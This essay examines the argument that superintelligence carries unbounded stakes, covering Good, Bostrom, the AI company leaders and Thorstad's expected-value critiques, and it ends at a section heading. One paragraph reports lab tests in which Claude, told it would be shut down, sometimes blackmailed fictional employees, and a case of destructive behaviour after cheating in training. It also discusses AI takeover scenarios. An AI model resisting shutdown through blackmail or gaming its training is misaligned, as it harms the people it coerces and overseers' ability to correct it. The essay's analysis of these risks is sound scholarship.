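# The claim that superintelligence carries unbounded stakes

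## What the stakes argument says and where it came from

Superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all kinds of thinking. The stakes argument is that such a system could bring the largest gain or loss in human history, so its risks (or, for some proponents, its benefits) should outrank other concerns. Many people who build or study advanced AI believe this. A statistician and a philosopher worked out most of the argument before any of today's leading AI companies existed. The heads of those companies now make it too, so people argue about their motives as well as the reasoning.

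The physicist Stephen Hawking stated the claim plainly in a speech at the opening of a research centre in October 2016. He said that the arrival of powerful AI would be "either the best, or the worst thing, ever to happen to humanity", and that nobody yet knew which. The speech appears in the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*.

### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

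1. Superintelligence is possible.
2. Its effects could reach everyone and last.
3. Those effects could be very good or very bad.
4. So superintelligence deserves priority over other concerns.

Hawking thought superintelligence was possible because he saw no deep difference between what a brain and a computer can achieve. If he was right, computers can in principle match and then exceed human intelligence, though this gives no basis for predicting when. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, counts an intellect as superintelligent only if it vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills. The chess computer Deep Blue doesn't qualify because it was good at only one thing. A corporation doesn't qualify either, because it is too loosely integrated to count as a single intellect.

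Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, gave reasons to think the effects of superintelligence would reach everyone and would last. He pointed out that software costs almost nothing to copy, and that the first superintelligence might plan and invent so much better than people that nobody could stop it. He then argued that it would keep whatever goal it started with, good or bad, because an agent whose top goal is X has a reason not to change itself if it foresees that the change would make X less likely.

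That last step assumes a machine with one clearly defined top goal, as Bostrom said. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, doubts that real systems look like this. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that Anthropic's researchers find AI models psychologically much messier, with a range of humanlike motives absorbed from human writing. He still sees a danger, because some of a model's odd behaviours could be coherent, persistent and destructive without a single master goal behind them.

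Bostrom thought superintelligence could end disease, poverty and ageing. He also warned of a machine that serves only its makers, a machine that turns the Earth into paperclip factories because someone specified its goal badly, and a false utopia that has irreversibly lost something essential to human life. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen argues that one technology could do both good and harm on this scale because deep understanding always makes the world easier to manipulate, for any purpose. Relativity and quantum mechanics, for example, contributed to both modern medicine and nuclear weapons. Nielsen expects superintelligence to be the most dangerous and the most enabling technology ever, but he finds the current arguments both for and against existential risk rather weak.

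Hawking's "either the best, or the worst" is stronger than the argument requires, since the premise is only that superintelligence could be one or the other. His wording rules out everything in between, including a superintelligence that matters about as much as electricity did.

### Expected value, and the step to priority

The conclusion that superintelligence deserves priority usually rests on expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a government can pay for one of two programmes. One saves 1,000 lives for certain. The other has a 1% chance of saving 1,000,000 lives and a 99% chance of saving nobody, so its expected value is

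0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 10,000 lives.

By this measure the gamble is ten times better than the sure thing, even though it will almost certainly fail. If the prize were a hundred times larger, at 100 million lives, the probability could drop to 1 in 10,000 and the expected value would still be 10,000 lives. A big enough outcome makes up for a small probability. This reasoning is behind Bostrom's 2003 remark that "the enormity of the consequences" justified giving superintelligence serious attention even if it was unlikely to come soon.

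Whether a risk that deserves serious attention should also get priority depends on how much working on it would change the odds. If a research programme lowered the probability of an accident that kills 8 billion people by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save 8 million lives in expectation (0.001 × 8 billion), but if it left the probability unchanged, it would save nobody. So the argument needs a further premise, which its short versions leave out, that people can change the odds by enough to compare well with what the same money and attention would achieve elsewhere.

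### Three meanings of "unbounded"

Some people go further and say the stakes have no limit. They may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

People who call the stakes unbounded may mean that there is no limit to how many people or how much territory superintelligence could affect. Bostrom's list of its likely inventions includes space probes that copy themselves, so the territory could extend beyond the Earth. Physics does set a limit, however, because nothing travels faster than light and the universe is expanding, which carries distant galaxies away too fast for any probe that leaves today to catch them. The region within reach is enormous, and Bostrom has estimated how many people could live there, but it holds a finite amount of matter and energy.

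People who call the stakes unbounded may mean that the loss would be total and irreversible. Such a loss is called an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential, as under a worldwide tyranny that never ended. An existential risk is the risk of such an event. In this sense, "unbounded" refers to the impossibility of recovery rather than the size of the loss. A gambler who loses his last fifty dollars has lost everything, but the amount is still only fifty dollars. Finality also matters because engineers have made most technologies safe by studying accidents, and nobody would be left to study an extinction.

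Or they may mean unbounded utility, a scale of value with no upper limit or no lower limit. For any number, however large, some possible outcome scores above it (or, for losses, below its negative). If the value of a future is the number of happy lives in it, *n*, the scale is unbounded. If the value is instead *n* / (*n* + 10 billion), then 10 billion lives score 0.5 and 90 billion score 0.9. More lives always score higher on this scale too, but it is bounded because no population scores 1 or more. No experiment can decide between the two formulas, because they concern how to value outcomes, not which outcomes could happen.

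Someone can therefore consistently think that superintelligence might drive humanity extinct and reject unbounded utility. Public discussion tends to blur this distinction. In headlines such as Computerworld's *Stephen Hawking: Humanity could be 'infinitely helped' by AI*, "infinitely" is an ordinary intensifier, but a decision theorist would read it as a claim with alarming consequences.

### From Good to the AI companies

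As early as 1951, Alan Turing thought that people should at some stage expect machines to take control, as Muehlhauser (2012) records in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. The mechanism that most later writers rely on comes from Irving John Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on German codes during the war. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

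Good opened the paper by declaring that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He attached the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", which people who quote him often leave out. *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, by the film-maker James Barrat, includes the condition. It also describes a biographical note from 1998 in which Good, by then 82, suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

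Bostrom's 2003 paper gave the argument its two-sided form. It too favored developing superintelligence quickly, though with great care, because superintelligence could protect people from other dangers, such as nanotechnology in war. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) was read in the technology industry. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended it on Twitter that August and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons (Pasick 2014, *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*). In October he told an audience at MIT that AI could be the "biggest existential threat" to humanity and called for international regulation (Kedmey 2014, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like summoning the demon*).

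Many AI researchers found Bostrom's views implausible, or a distraction from nearer benefits and moral problems, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex". The critics argued partly that robots at the time could barely open doors. That argument is weaker now, but the complaint about distraction doesn't depend on it.

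In February 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* (Altman, 2015) that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone. The machine wouldn't need to hate people, he wrote; it might remove them in pursuit of some other goal, much as people wash bacteria off their hands. In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, he asked governments to regulate the development of such systems. He granted that the systems could solve many serious problems, but said this outcome was "not the default case". He especially thanked Amodei for reading drafts. Altman had not yet co-founded OpenAI, which matters for judging his sincerity. That June he told an interviewer that AI would probably end the world, "but in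 the meantime, there'll be great companies" (quoted in Galef, 2015, *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*).

The signatories of a one-sentence statement of 30 May 2023 held that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...", such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. No leader of Meta had signed. The statement makes a weaker claim than the full stakes argument because it puts AI level with pandemics and nuclear war, not above them. It also leaves out the possible gains from AI.

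A statement of 22 October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" (quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*). Hinton, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon all signed it (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The organiser, the Future of Life Institute, later counted almost 65,000 signatories, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

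### Amodei's essay of January 2026

The longest recent version of the argument by a company head is Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* put at 38 pages. Amodei defines "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works alone on tasks that take days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it could arrive within one or two years, or considerably later.

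Amodei then asks the reader to imagine 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner or statesman, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027. He lists five things that should worry a national security adviser: the newcomers might have hostile aims of their own; terrorists might use them; a government or company might use them to seize power; they might wreck the labour market or concentrate wealth; and the speed of change might destabilise society in ways nobody foresees. Only some of these are existential catastrophes. Mass unemployment, for example, is a grave harm from which a society can recover.

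To show the danger of hostile aims, Amodei points to laboratory tests. When experimenters told Anthropic's model Claude that they were going to shut it down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown, and other developers' models often did the same. Critics object that such experiments trap the model in an artificial situation. Amodei answers that ordinary training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed, and he cites a case where Claude began behaving destructively after cheating in real production training environments. These results are evidence that developers don't fully control what they train, but much weaker evidence that a future system would try to take over the world. Amodei himself says that disaster is neither inevitable nor even probable from first principles. He calls the odds good and expects "a hugely better world" if people handle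 the risks well.

He nonetheless wants people to recognise the "overriding importance" of the issue and to put political effort into it ahead of the thousands of others in the news. He asks governments for comparatively modest measures, mainly transparency laws and controls on chip exports, with tougher rules if stronger evidence appears. He rejects the idea that no action is too extreme when the fate of humanity is at stake, chiefly because in practice it provokes a backlash.

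Company leaders have continued to make such statements. Constantin (2026) reported on 30 November, in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, that Altman and his OpenAI colleague Greg Brockman want AI developers to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each step up. A month earlier, Anthropic had filed a share prospectus, as Parekh (2026) noted in *AI: OpenAI's 'Trillion AIs' Future, as Anthropic Goes Public*.

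### The charge against the companies

AI executives did not invent the idea that AI is dangerous to advertise their products, though some people believe they did. In *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*, Katja Grace says she was debating the subject with worried people in California in 2009, a year before DeepMind existed and twelve years before Anthropic did. One of her readers replied that the executives obviously hadn't invented the idea, but might well be using it.

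The serious form of the charge is that talk of machines that could save or end the world helps AI companies attract investors and customers, obtain rules that suit them, and draw attention away from the harms their products do now. This could be true even if the stakes argument is sound and the executives believe it.

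## How the size of the stakes is calculated

The best-known estimates of what humanity could lose come from Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which covers existential risks of every kind, including AI. Bostrom reasoned that the loss from an existential catastrophe is whatever would have existed without it, so he estimated how many people could live in the future.

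### Bostrom's figures

Bostrom began with people living on the Earth. Suppose the planet stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for a hundred years. Then the number of lives to come is

10⁹ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁶ lives,

or more than a million for every person now alive. He considered this conservative, since a billion people is about an eighth of the present population and nobody in the calculation ever leaves the planet.

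The figures are larger if people leave Earth. Bostrom estimated that the part of the universe humanity could reach would support at least 10³⁴ years of biological human life, or 10³² lives of a hundred years each. He then dropped the assumption that people need bodies. If computers could simulate human brains in enough detail to produce experiences like ours, and a spacefaring civilisation built such computers on a grand scale, he put the total at 10⁵⁴ years of experience or more, which is at least 10⁵² lives. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, still used 10⁵² as an example of how many people the future could hold.

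The whole step from 10³² to 10⁵² comes from the software. Anyone who quotes the larger figure has assumed that simulated brains are possible and conscious, that their lives are worth living, and that some future civilisation will want to run them in staggering numbers. Bostrom allowed for doubt about this by supposing only a 1% chance that 10⁵² was right. He then asked what it would be worth to cut existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point. A percentage point is 10⁻², so the cut is 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻² = 10⁻²⁰, and the product is

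10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives.

Bostrom instead valued the cut in risk at "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", which is 10¹¹ × 10⁹ = 10²⁰ lives and too small by a factor of ten billion. The error understates his case and doesn't change his conclusion, because 10²⁰ is still about a billion times the number of people who have ever lived. But a figure that can be wrong by that much without affecting the conclusion is not much like an ordinary estimate.

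His smaller calculation does give the printed result. A cut of one millionth of one percentage point is 10⁻⁸, and 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ is 10⁸, or 100 million lives.

### People who do not exist yet

Almost everyone in these calculations will exist only if humanity survives. Ethicists have long disagreed about whether such people count, and the disagreement can't be resolved with facts about stars or computers.

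The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the classic reason for counting future people, which David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, recalls at the start of *High risk, low reward*. Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with a war that kills everyone, and thought the second would be many times worse. Yet with 8 billion people alive, the second war kills only 80 million more than the first. If Parfit was right, most of what makes extinction so bad must be something other than the deaths.

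Bostrom thinks human extinction would be bad because of the future lives lost. Other philosophers point to humanity's unfinished projects, or to the end of every culture and all art and science. These would be terrible losses too, but they don't obviously grow in proportion to the number of people who might have lived. The end of music would be a great loss, for example, but it is hard to see why it would be 10⁵² times greater because 10⁵² people might have listened.

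Some philosophers don't count the unborn at all, because they think that creating a happy person is not good in itself, though making an existing person happier is. A couple who decide against having a child, for example, haven't deprived anyone, because the child never exists. This view is called neutrality, and Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, cites Jan Narveson and Johann Frick for it. He thinks it may hold even when the number of unborn people is astronomical. If the unborn don't count, how many there are makes no difference to the stakes.

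Neutrality has two problems of its own. First, most people think it would be wrong to create a child who would suffer terribly and die young, so they do count some possible people, and they need to explain why misery counts and happiness doesn't. Second, suppose a couple can have no child, a child with a good life or, if they wait a year, a different child with a better life. If having no child is exactly as good as having either, the two births must be equally good, and they plainly aren't. A defender can reply that "neutral" doesn't mean "exactly as good as", but then it is unclear how to include the view in a calculation.

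Compromise doesn't help much either. Someone who gives only a 1% chance to the view that future lives count in full, and who multiplies as Bostrom does, still has 10⁵⁰ lives on the table. (Whether moral doubts should enter a calculation in that way is itself disputed.)

If we count only the people alive today, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point saves 80 lives in expectation, compared with Bostrom's 100 million. His smaller cut of 10⁻²⁰ saves less than a billionth of one life, so nobody would fund it on that basis.

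Larger reductions in the risk of extinction are still well worth having. The charity evaluator GiveWell, whose estimate Thorstad uses as a benchmark, estimates that bed nets against malaria save a life for about $5,000. At that price, a programme that lowered the probability of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million living people in expectation, and would be worth funding at up to $400 billion. So people who care only about the living can still treat superintelligence as an urgent danger, provided they think the danger is substantial and that money or laws would reduce it. But they can no longer claim that it must outrank everything else however small the reduction in risk.

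### Whether extinction would lose all of it

Bostrom's calculation counts the entire future as lost in the catastrophe. This is roughly right for an asteroid, which would leave behind a dead or much simpler planet, but less so for a superintelligence that killed everyone, because it would survive and could build the probes and computers itself.

Nearly all of the 10⁵² lives belong to minds running on computers. If the machine's own minds were conscious and their lives went well, a count that treats simulated people as the equals of biological ones would have to include those lives as a gain. Bostrom's definition of existential risk allows for this, because it refers to the extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life", and a flourishing machine civilisation would not be such an extinction. But the machine might have no experiences at all, or might fill the galaxy with factories. The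 size of the loss therefore depends on what replaces humanity, which the figure of 10⁵² does not take into account.

Humanity's survival might lead to far fewer future people than the calculation assumes. Bostrom asked how many people the Earth could support, but Thorstad objects that demographers ask how many are likely to be born. Fertility has fallen to about 2.3 children per woman worldwide, from over 5 in 1965, and it is below the replacement level in most rich countries. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears projected that if worldwide fertility settles at 1.66, no more than 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even if no catastrophe kills humanity off. That is less than 1/300,000 of 10¹⁶.

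Thorstad acknowledges that projections over many centuries deserve little confidence, but the gap is so wide that a moderate recovery in birth rates would hardly close it. The demographic objection has little effect on the larger figure, because software can be copied and its numbers don't depend on people wanting children. Thorstad accepts that digital populations might expand far more readily than human ones. He adds that people who count digital minds in full may have to put the safety of those minds ahead of the well-being of humans, and he leaves readers to judge that implication.

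### What a risky future is worth

Thorstad's main correction is that multiplying by 10¹⁶ makes sense only if humanity, once past the present danger, can expect to survive for a billion years. But every later century brings dangers too. To have even a one in a hundred million chance of surviving those ten million centuries, humanity would need to keep existential risk below about two in a million per century. Many people who worry about existential risk think it is now vastly higher. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk by 2100 at one in six, and participants at a 2008 Oxford conference gave a median estimate of 19% for extinction. If the risk were 20% in every century, the chance of surviving a billion years, written as a decimal, would begin with a decimal point and more than 969,000 zeros.

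The remedy is to weight each century by the probability of reaching its end. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, takes the simplest version of the model from Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Call the value of one century of human life *v*, and the risk of extinction in each century *r*. Assume that both stay the same for ever and that extinction ends all value. Then humanity survives the first century with probability 1 − *r*, the first two with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The value of the future is the sum

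*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

When *r* is 20%, this is 0.8*v*/0.2, or 4*v*, so the future is worth four centuries. When *r* is 0.1%, it is worth 999 centuries. Thorstad applies the same weights to Bostrom's population of a billion and finds that a 20% risk per century reduces the 10¹⁶ lives to about 4 billion in expectation, half the number of people alive today.

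Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later centuries as they were. If *r* is 20% and *f* is 10%, the risk falls from 20% to 18%. The gain is the extra chance of surviving multiplied by what survival is worth. The extra chance is *fr*, here 0.02. Survival is worth this century plus everything after it, *v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which simplifies to *v*/*r*, here 5*v*. So

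gain = *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*, or 0.02 × 5*v* = 0.1*v*.

The risk per century, *r*, cancels out of the calculation. A higher risk means there is more danger to remove, but it also makes the future after this century worth less, because the same risk returns in every later century. Halving this century's risk from 20% to 10% is therefore worth the same as halving it from 2% to 1%. Removing this century's risk altogether gains only *v*, the value of one century.

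If ten billion people live in a century, a tenth of a century amounts to a billion lives. That is a reason to take extinction very seriously, but it is far less than 10³⁰.

In this model, lowering risk by a fixed amount does less for the long-run future when the world is more dangerous, which is awkward for people who want to warn about the danger. A programme that lowers risk by a tenth of a percentage point has a value of 0.001*v*/*r*, which comes to 0.005*v* if the risk is 20% and 0.5*v* if the risk is 0.2%. Thorstad concludes that many people in this debate may have been making arguments that support their opponents.

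The same reasoning applies to reducing one danger among several. Thorstad's *Three mistakes* paper, published in the journal *Ethics* in 2024 as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, reworks Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's estimate of the cost-effectiveness of a $250 billion programme that makes biological catastrophe 1% less likely. On their most favourable figures, the programme costs about 13 cents per year of life saved, assuming that humanity otherwise lasts a million years with ten billion people. Thorstad finds that the cost rises to $50 after adding a 20% risk of extinction per century from all causes together, and to $250 after also assuming that the programme lowers the risk only in the present century. The best global health charities save a year of life for roughly $100. Likewise, AI safety does much less for the distant future if something else is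 likely to wipe out humanity a century or two later.

### Growth

In a forum discussion of his work, also titled *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad himself called the assumption that every century will be equally valuable "bonkers". So he tried letting the value of a century grow. If value rises with the square of the number of centuries, cutting risk from 20% to 18% gains 4.5*v*. If it rises with the cube, as it might if people spread through space in every direction at a steady speed, the gain is 60.5*v*. These gains are large but not astronomical, because at 20% risk per century humanity probably won't last long enough to enjoy much of the growth.

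Faster growth can make the sum infinite. With a 20% risk per century, this happens if the value of a century grows by 25% every century for ever, a rate of less than 0.25% a year. Thorstad thinks growth of this kind cannot continue. At 2.1% a year, which is close to forecasts for this century, income per person would exceed 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries.

That answer works against growth that never ends, but a reader in the forum discussion proposed growth that is very fast and then stops. The reader argued that a civilisation using most of the sun's energy might produce over a billion times as much value per century as the present one. In the extreme case where the jump came at the end of this century and the risk stayed at 20% afterwards, surviving this century would be worth about 4 billion *v*, and the cut of two percentage points would gain 80 million *v*. Thorstad replied that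 he hadn't considered growth of that shape and invited the reader to work it out. The case is especially relevant to superintelligence because its proponents expect such a jump.

### The time of perils

Most defenders of astronomical stakes reply that the risk won't stay high, rather than relying on a jump of this kind. The time of perils is the hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the present period. The idea owes much to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined civilisations on many worlds discovering science and, soon afterwards, the means to destroy themselves. In his account, some survive by setting limits soon enough, and the others perish.

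Keep the risk at 20% for this century, and let it fall to 0.01% per century from then on. Surviving this century is now worth *v*/0.0001, or 10,000*v*, where before it was worth 5*v*. The same cut from 20% to 18% gains

0.02 × 10,000*v* = 200*v*.

The action and the present danger are the same as before, but the gain is two thousand times larger, entirely because of a belief about centuries after everyone now alive has died.

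How long the perils last matters as much as how far the risk falls. The table shows the gain from the same cut in risk under different assumptions. Thorstad's figures start with perils lasting two centuries, and the one-century column follows from his formula.

| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
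| 1% | 2*v* | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 20*v* | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 200*v* | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3*v* | 0.1*v* |

*High risk, low reward* explains the fall from left to right with a comparison. Someone who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend, with a long and happy life to follow, should do a great deal to survive the weekend. Someone who faces the same chance every day for a year will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper describes the perilous period as shorter than 50 centuries, with a risk below 1% afterwards and each century more valuable than the last. Those limits are too generous unless value grows very quickly, because a perilous period of 20 centuries easily meets them and yields 3*v* at best.

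Even the largest figure in the table gives far less than Bostrom's product. If the perils end after this century and ten billion people live in each century thereafter, his 10⁻²⁰ reduction in risk gains 10⁻²⁰ × 10,000*v*, or a millionth of one life. If humanity instead filled the Milky Way straight away, at the 10²⁵ lives per century that Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill have estimated it could hold, the same reduction would gain about a billion lives. A gain of 10³⁰ lives requires safety, expansion and vast numbers of digital minds together.

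That level of safety would also be new. Ord estimates the risk from natural causes alone, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at about one in ten thousand (0.01%) per century. A total risk of 0.01% would therefore leave almost no room for risk from human inventions, which Ord thinks account for nearly all of today's risk.

Thorstad examines several reasons for expecting the risk to fall this far and finds them inadequate. Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would grow wiser, but Thorstad asks how, and how much that would help. If all nations acted as one, for instance, they would weigh everyone's interests, not only their own citizens'. But two countries already contain more than 15% of the world's people each, and even a country with only 5% would have at most twenty times as many people to care about, while the risk would have to fall by a factor of two thousand.

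Leopold Aschenbrenner offered an economic argument, which Thorstad counts among the best, that risk should first rise and then fall towards zero. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their happiness and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. Thorstad objects that in Aschenbrenner's model consumption creates the risk, whereas the dangers that pessimists fear most come from new technology. Safety technology can itself be dangerous, because a system that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. And the argument assumes that societies will spend as much on safety as they should, which they haven't done so far.

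Others, including Musk, put their hopes in settling other planets. That would protect against an asteroid, but Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would be safe from a superintelligence able to take over the Earth.

### Whether superintelligence would end the perils

Superintelligence itself is the strongest candidate for ending the perils. Bostrom welcomed it in a 2003 paper partly as a protection against other dangers, and in his 2014 book he described how a single authority might come to manage them all. A superintelligence with good goals could detect an engineered virus early, stop wars, and prevent anyone from building a second, hostile machine. Human generations can't bind their successors, and one reckless century can undo the precautions of many earlier ones. A machine that doesn't age and has reason to preserve its goals could keep the risk low for as long as it ran.

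If this is right, superintelligence explains both halves of the hypothesis: risk is high now because people may build it badly, and will be low later because they may build it well. The hypothesis then no longer looks like a coincidence. Superintelligence also differs from other existential risks, because building it well might remove the other dangers, whereas preventing a pandemic leaves them unchanged.

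Thorstad does not refute this argument in these papers. He sets it aside in a footnote to *High risk, low reward*, because answering it would involve conceptual and empirical questions about AI that are too large for the paper. His conclusion that the time of perils lacks good support therefore applies only to the other routes. This is a considerable gap, since many people who believe in the time of perils do so because of AI.

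His objections still show that the argument works only if the machine ends the perils within a century or two and then keeps the risk near zero for thousands of centuries. Several rival superintelligences might do neither. A single one with enough power to prevent every catastrophe would also have enough power to impose a permanent tyranny, which is itself an existential catastrophe. According to *Charting the precipice*, the argument also requires that existential risk is high now, that AI can greatly reduce the other risks, that the future will be good (for animals as well as people), and that the right moral theory adds up the value of all future lives. Each of these claims is open to dispute, and the essay concludes that they are unlikely to all be true.

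Even a low credence can leave a large expected gain. If someone gives each of four independent premises a 50% chance, the chance that all four hold is about 6%. The expected gain is then 6% of 200*v*, or 12*v*, which is over a hundred times the 0.1*v* that Thorstad's simple model allows. To bring the expected gain down to that level, they would have to be more than 99.9% sure that the perils won't end in this way.

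Some of Thorstad's critics think nobody is entitled to such confidence. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks a very low probability of surviving for a billion years would be as overconfident as a very high one. In the forum discussion, however, one reader pointed out that risk might rise steadily, swing up and down, or wander at random, and that many ways of weighing these patterns favour lasting danger over a return to safety. Another reader asked whether someone frozen today and woken in the 41st century should really assume that the world was still as dangerous as in the 21st. Someone replied that the sleeper's survival would already be evidence that the risk was lower than people feared.

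These readers disagreed about whether the hypothesis should be given a probability of one in ten or one in many thousands, and there is little basis for choosing between those estimates without a detailed account of how the technology will develop. The arithmetic can make choosing seem unnecessary. If the risk after the perils were one in a billion per century, the cut from 20% to 18% would gain 20 million *v*, so even a one-in-a-million chance of such a future would be worth 20*v*. Someone who lets so small a probability decide the question has moved a long way towards fanaticism, the view that a tiny probability of a large enough benefit outweighs any certain modest good.

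## What happens to expected value when payoffs have no upper limit

Bostrom's and Thorstad's calculations used very large but finite payoffs. If utility, a numerical score for outcomes, is unbounded, expected value can give answers that hardly anyone accepts, or no answer at all. This is awkward because maximising expected utility is the orthodox advice for choosing under uncertainty, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* notes.

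### The St Petersburg game

A casino tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player gets $2 if the first head comes on the first toss, $4 if it comes on the second, $8 if it comes on the third, and so on. The chance that the first head comes on toss *n* is 1/2ⁿ and the prize is 2ⁿ dollars, so the expected value of a ticket is

(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞.

Someone who maximises expected money should therefore pay any price for a ticket. Yet half of all players get $2, and only one in 512 gets more than $1,000.

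The infinite expected value depends on prizes that no casino could pay. If the casino can pay at most 2⁴⁰ dollars, about $1.1 trillion, the ticket has an expected value of $41. Any limit on the prizes, however high, makes the expected value finite.

The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed a different solution in 1738. An extra dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, so he measured the value of money by its logarithm. On that scale the ticket is worth only $4 to someone with no other money. But if utility has no maximum, the casino can, at least in theory, restore the problem by raising the prizes until their utilities double with each toss. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) traces this point back at least to Karl Menger in 1934.

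### Pascal's mugging

Pascal's mugging needs only one prize, unlike the St Petersburg game, which needs an endless list of them. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem in 2007 after Blaise Pascal, who had argued that even a small chance of heaven was worth a religious life. Two years later, Bostrom wrote a short dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with far more than it contains. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger claims to have magical powers and raises the offer.

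Suppose Pascal thinks there is one chance in a trillion that the mugger will deliver. If the mugger promises 100 trillion extra days of happy life, the offer is worth 100 days in expectation, and Pascal should hand over the wallet. He could become more sceptical as the promises grow, but the probability he assigns would always have to fall at least as fast as the promises grew. If a promise ten times as large always seemed a ninth as likely, rather than a tenth, some promise would eventually be large enough to justify handing over the wallet.

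The problem can arise in any choice, even without a mugger. Posting a letter, for example, has a tiny chance of enormous consequences. If payoffs have no upper limit, chances like that can outweigh everything the sender knows about the letter.

Tarsney (2019) points out in *Exceeding Expectations* that literally infinite payoffs make matters worse. Any chance of an infinite gain then beats any finite gain, and a 1% chance has the same expected value as a 90% chance, because both are infinite. This undermines the case for AI safety as much as it supports it, because if extinction were an infinite loss, cutting its probability from 90% to 1% would not change the expected loss.

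### The devil's offers

Beckstead and Thomas use a story to show that abandoning expected value does not remove the difficulty. A dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years and works with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999². Each further exchange also multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999, so each looks like a good deal. After 50,000 exchanges, she has a ticket for 10 to the power of 50,000 years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and she dies that night.

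She had three alternatives:

- **Fanaticism:** she takes every exchange. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness.
- **Timidity:** she refuses one of the exchanges because, at that point, no prize of any size would make up for a slightly smaller chance of getting it.
- **Giving up transitivity:** she holds that each ticket is better than the one before, but that the last is not better than the first. Transitivity is the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

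Someone who is never timid will always accept a slightly smaller chance of winning if the payoff is large enough. A chain of such exchanges will take her from a certain payoff to an arbitrarily small chance of a much larger one. If "better than" is transitive, the end of the chain is better than the start. She must therefore be timid, accept that conclusion, or reject transitivity.

Beckstead and Thomas mostly set the third alternative aside. A standard objection to it is that it leaves people open to exploitation. If the woman preferred each new ticket to the one before it but preferred the first ticket to the final one, the devil could charge her a little for each exchange, charge her again to swap the final ticket for the first, and repeat the cycle.

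### The price of timidity

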